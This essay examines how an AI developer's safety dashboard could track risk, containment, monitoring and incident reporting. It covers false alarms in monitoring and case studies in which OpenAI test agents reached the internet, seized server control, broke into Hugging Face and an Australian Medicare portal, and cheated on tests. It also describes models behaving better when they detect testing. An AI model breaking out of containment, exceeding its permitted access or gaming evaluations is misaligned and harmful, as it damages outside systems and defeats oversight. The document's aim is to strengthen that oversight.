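Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year, 5% would succeed with the model's help, and the tolerance is one successful attack in ten years. Without safeguards, ten attacks a year would succeed, so the safeguards must block 99% of attempts. If a new model raises the chance of success to 10%, they must block 99.5%. The dashboard can let a better safeguard make up for a more dangerous model here because both affect the same attacks, but it should not let a good biology safeguard make up for a weak cyber one.

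Choosing the tolerance is difficult. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it, as they do in aviation, where the US limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. They found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. One example they give is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If ten developers each adopted that limit and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such event would be 65%. To keep the total at 10%, each developer's limit would have to be about 1%.

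Developers' existing frameworks provide little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only 6% for its key control indicators. Its developer rated each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards, but set no level that the remaining risk had to stay below. However, the paper's grades are themselves weighted averages, so a developer that matched none of its danger thresholds with a containment requirement would lose only about five points out of 100 in the group of criteria that includes the control indicators. Those requirements are worth half of a part that counts for 35% of the control indicators, which count for 30% of the group.

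### The Ivey diagnostic

*In the AI race the best brakes win* (Ivey Business School, Canada, 2026) describes a much simpler tool that Hubert Pun, a professor at the school, designed for boards of companies that use AI. Directors assess each AI project on three dimensions. Reversibility is the ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover before the harm becomes permanent. Stewardship means that a named person, not a committee, answers for what the system produces and can challenge the technical team. Criticality is the damage a failure could do.

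Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 1. Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic* combines them as follows:

Readiness = reversibility + stewardship + (1 − criticality)

A total below 1.0 is red, 1.0 to 1.9 is yellow, and 2.0 or more is green. Two rules override the total. A project is red if reversibility and stewardship are both 0.4 or lower, and it can be green only if both are at least 0.6. The table applies these rules to four hypothetical projects.

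| Project | Reversibility | Stewardship | Criticality | Total | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible but harmless, with a perfect owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | Yellow or red |
| Irreversible and highly critical, with a perfect owner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Yellow |
| Harmless, with weak brakes and a weak owner | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 | Red |
| Highly critical, with perfect brakes and a perfect owner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | Green |

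The irreversible but harmless project scores 2 out of 3 and isn't automatically rated red. It can't be green because its reversibility is below 0.6, but the instructions don't specify whether it should be yellow or red. This gap matters little in practice because a harmless failure doesn't need to be reversed.

The second project is a more serious problem. If it fails, the company suffers the worst possible damage and can't undo any of it, yet the project is only yellow because its excellent owner offsets its inability to recover. The school describes the red zone as covering projects where accountability is unclear, recovery is too slow *or* the consequences are too significant, but under the formula neither slow recovery nor extreme criticality is enough on its own to make a project red.

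The automatic red also has the least effect on the most critical projects. When reversibility and stewardship are both 0.4, any project with criticality above 0.8 already has a total below 1.0, so the override changes the result only for less critical projects, such as the harmless one in the table.

Multiplying the scores would work better than adding them. If the dashboard calculated criticality × (1 − reversibility), the result would be 1 for the second project and 0 for the other three. A rule that marked any project above 0.5 as red would then correctly stop only the second, however good its owner was.

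The diagnostic is nonetheless quick enough for directors with no technical training to apply to every project. Ivey also tells them to fill it in separately, then compare answers and treat large differences as a warning. Averaging their scores would hide those differences.

### Six indicators for a developer

A company that trains and tests its own models needs a different page. The first step in designing it is to list the critical breaches, before anyone discusses weights. If designers choose weights first, they tend to treat each breach as a large deduction, and other results can then offset it. For a hypothetical developer, the list might be:

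- a model reaches a danger level for which the company has no written safeguards
- the safeguards on a released model are too weak for its level
- an agent (a model that acts through software tools) gets into a system or network that staff meant to keep it out of
- nobody responds to a very serious alert
- the company knows that its agent entered someone else's system but hasn't told the owner
- the repair of an earlier breach is overdue

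Each critical breach becomes the red threshold for one indicator. The dashboard should show the basis for every threshold, because a limit from a risk calculation deserves more confidence than one a committee picked.

| Indicator | Amber | Red | Basis of the red threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Tests suggest a model is near the next level | A model reaches a level without written safeguards | The company's framework |
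| Safeguards | Between 0.5% and 1% of expert attacks may succeed | More than 1% may succeed | Risk tolerance and risk model |
| Containment | Staff have not yet explained an alert | An agent gets past a barrier | Any breach counts |
| Monitoring | Monitors cover less than 99% of agent runs | A very serious alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes | Company rule |
| Notifying outsiders | Staff are checking whether an agent entered an outside system | Three days pass after the first evidence and the owner has not confirmed receiving a warning | The 72-hour limit in New York's law on AI incidents |
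| Repairs | Any repair is late | The repair of a red breach is late | Judgement |

The word "may" in the safeguards row allows for sampling error. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and five succeed, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be slightly above 1% at 95% confidence. The row should then be red, because this case calls for what Ellis terms the fail-safe stance. Four successes would be just few enough to keep it out of red. Even if no attempts succeed, testers need about 300 to support a claim that the true rate is below 1%.

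With six rows, the dashboard has little need for a composite score. The override can set the overall colour to that of the worst row, which removes the need for weights. Printing the number of red and amber rows beside the overall colour would let readers tell a page with one red row from a page with four, though both would be red.

Two of the breaches also need gates. A red rating for safeguards blocks a model's release, or restricts the model if it is already on sale. A red rating for containment pauses every run that shares the affected equipment. If the company also publishes ordinary scores, the public version of the dashboard could flag breaches separately, as ICAO does for aviation.

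Once a row turns red, it should stay red until someone outside the responsible team has established the cause and checked the repair. The NRC's parallel findings work the same way. The reviewer must be free to choose which dates and records to examine. Otherwise the team can limit the review to the part of the problem it already understands.

Missing data needs its own state. If nobody has looked for a breach, the row should be grey rather than green. A safeguards row that stays grey for 30 days should count as red, because otherwise a company could avoid bad results by not testing. When experts disagree about a result, the dashboard should mark the row as disputed and show the competing figures. Rows can also depend on each other. If monitors cover only half of all agent runs, the company can't know that containment is intact, so the containment row should be grey.

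Finally, the company has to decide who may override the dashboard. The chief executive could let work continue despite a red row, but would have to tell the board within a day and publish the reasons within ten working days. The row would stay red in the meantime. The company could withhold technical details until it had fixed a flaw, but would still have to disclose that it had made an exception.

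### How many false alarms?

Breaches are rare and agent runs are numerous, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs a day and one breach every 60 days. Its monitor catches 90% of breaches and raises a serious alert on one in every 10,000 harmless runs. Over 60 days, staff would get about 600 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 real ones. About one alert in 670 would be real, and people who have dismissed hundreds of false alerts may well dismiss the real one too.

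A second, independent monitor could reduce false alerts. If it reviewed every alert, rejected 99% of the false ones and kept 95% of the real ones, about six false alerts would remain and one in eight alerts would be real. However, the two monitors together would miss 14.5% of breaches, compared with 10% for the first alone.

Six false alerts in 60 days are probably tolerable if each pauses one group of runs for half an hour, but not if each stops the whole company for a week. An unexplained alert should therefore turn the containment row amber, and only a confirmed breach should turn it red. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts works only if somebody responds to them, so the company is also developing a way to stop tests automatically when nobody does.

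### Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, shows what the containment row could have changed. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off, but gave them access to an internal server that supplied software packages. The models used this server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for material to help them solve the test. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's technical report with the colours the hypothetical dashboard should have shown.

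| Date | What happened | Containment row |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reached the internet through the server, and around this time a team noticed agents with forbidden internet access | Red, so runs that use the server pause |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Still red |
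| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, and took it offline | Still red |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed with a rebuilt server | Still red, so no tests resume without outside approval |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw | Avoided if the tests are still paused |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Avoided if the tests are still paused |

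On this reading, the row would have turned red more than six weeks before the break-in. Even if the team had not passed on its observation in May, the alert on 27 June would have left two weeks to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

This result deserves some suspicion, because it is easy to design a dashboard that works on a past event. Pausing every run that used the server would have been expensive, and in May the agents seemed to be looking for missing files. An outside reviewer might also have approved the rebuilt server without finding the second flaw. But the fixed rule turns a row red whenever an agent gets past a barrier, even if nobody has realised how significant the event is. That would have helped in early July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible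 for incident response did not then know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was.

The latch would also have mattered after the break-in. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. Two days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the published break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect the break-in to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

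OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, for an independent assessment covering only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the 27 June decision not to stop and the repairs of 5 and 6 July. The review could still explain how the agents behaved, but it could not count as independent closure of the breach.

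OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would be an improvement if somebody acted on the alert, but the estimate is the company's own.

### The Medicare portal

The second event began earlier but took much longer to come to light. On 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament, sets out what followed:

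| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

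The containment row could not have turned red on 19 June, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in. The indicators at Davis-Besse had the same limitation. But OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work, so on the hypothetical dashboard the monitoring row would probably have been amber and the containment row grey. The board would have learned that much of the research work was going unchecked, but not that an agent had broken into anything.

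To its credit, OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past runs. But the dashboard's row for notifying outsiders would have turned red by 15 August at the latest, and OpenAI did not email the agency until almost four weeks after that. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could still have exploited it. The agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

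Part of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The notification row should therefore require a reply, not just a sent message. The agency also rated the impact "low", presumably because no patient data seemed to be involved. That rating may be fair for the data, but it does not reflect the importance of what could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. A scale for such incidents should rate the agent's actions separately from any data it took.

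### The delays against the reporting rules

Several new rules set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The European Union's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

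OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for disclosing safety issues. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on 16 September that the company was introducing an internal process for raising such issues. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve.

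For comparison, the table applies these deadlines to the Medicare incident as if each period had begun on 12 August. Some of the rules may not have legally covered the incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| California | 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI, minor investigation | 12 business days | 28 August |
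| **OpenAI's email to Services Australia** | **29 days** | **Sent 10 September** |

OpenAI would have missed all four. It would have met them all in the Hugging Face case, because it warned the company on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later.

The comparison also shows three gaps in the rules. First, California's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in where some files are stolen but nobody is hurt may not qualify. Second, OpenAI's own deadlines have an exception for complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties, as both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents did. Incidents with victims are therefore the most likely to have no deadline. Third, the government rules require a report to a public authority, which may not own the affected system, so a developer could report to California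 on time while an Australian agency still did not know that its portal was open.

The deadlines also run from discovery. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare incident and 29 to report it, so even a rule requiring immediate reporting would have removed only about a third of the delay. The dashboard should show both intervals. If it showed only the time from discovery to report, a company could look for incidents less often without scoring worse.

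The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no common standard for disclosing cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. The company offers its own process as a first step and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. A disclosure deadline that runs from when an agent may have entered someone else's system would be a good first criterion, because it leaves little room for argument about how much the incident mattered.

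### What the colours can't measure

The NRC can estimate how much a broken pump and a string of unplanned shutdowns each add to the yearly chance of core damage, and set thresholds from those estimates. AI has no comparable quantity. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, points out that many AI algorithms are too complex and opaque for engineers to describe fully how they perform, particularly in situations unlike their training data. Most thresholds on the dashboard are therefore based on judgement or company rules. Even the 1% limit for safeguards depends on guesses about how many criminals will try to get around them.

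Valiaveedu also warns against treating AI failures as independent. Three safeguards that share a model and its blind spots may stop few more attacks than a single safeguard would, just as repeated inspections added little at Davis-Besse. One partial answer is what he calls a "guardian angel", a simpler and more predictable system that takes over when risk rises, so engineers can rely less on understanding the complicated one. In a test environment, an automatic shutdown that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement would serve the same purpose.

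Even capability tests can give contradictory results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. On a dashboard with an amber threshold at 40 hours and a red one at 100, the model could be green, amber or red. The dashboard should mark the result as disputed and show all three figures, because an average would hide the disagreement. It might also give cheating its own row, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get around a test.

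Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, as OpenAI conceded about Astra. A good test result should therefore never be enough to close a breach that occurred in real use.

The developer supplies almost all the data for the six rows, and its managers have the same reason to under-report as the oil executives whose bonuses depended on injury rates. Outsiders can supply some of what the developer leaves out. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems and announced it four days before OpenAI made the connection, so a regulator could let affected companies report directly to the dashboard. Outside reports could still miss incidents, as when Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.

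Random inspections would find few breaches. If one run in a million contains a breach, an inspector who reads 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Testing the monitors would be more useful. An outside body could secretly plant 50 imitation breaches among the company's runs each quarter and count how many the staff reported. If they reported 45, the board would know, without relying on the company's word, that the system catches roughly nine in ten breaches of that kind. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, but it runs them itself. The method can't show how well staff would catch a kind of breach that nobody has thought to imitate.
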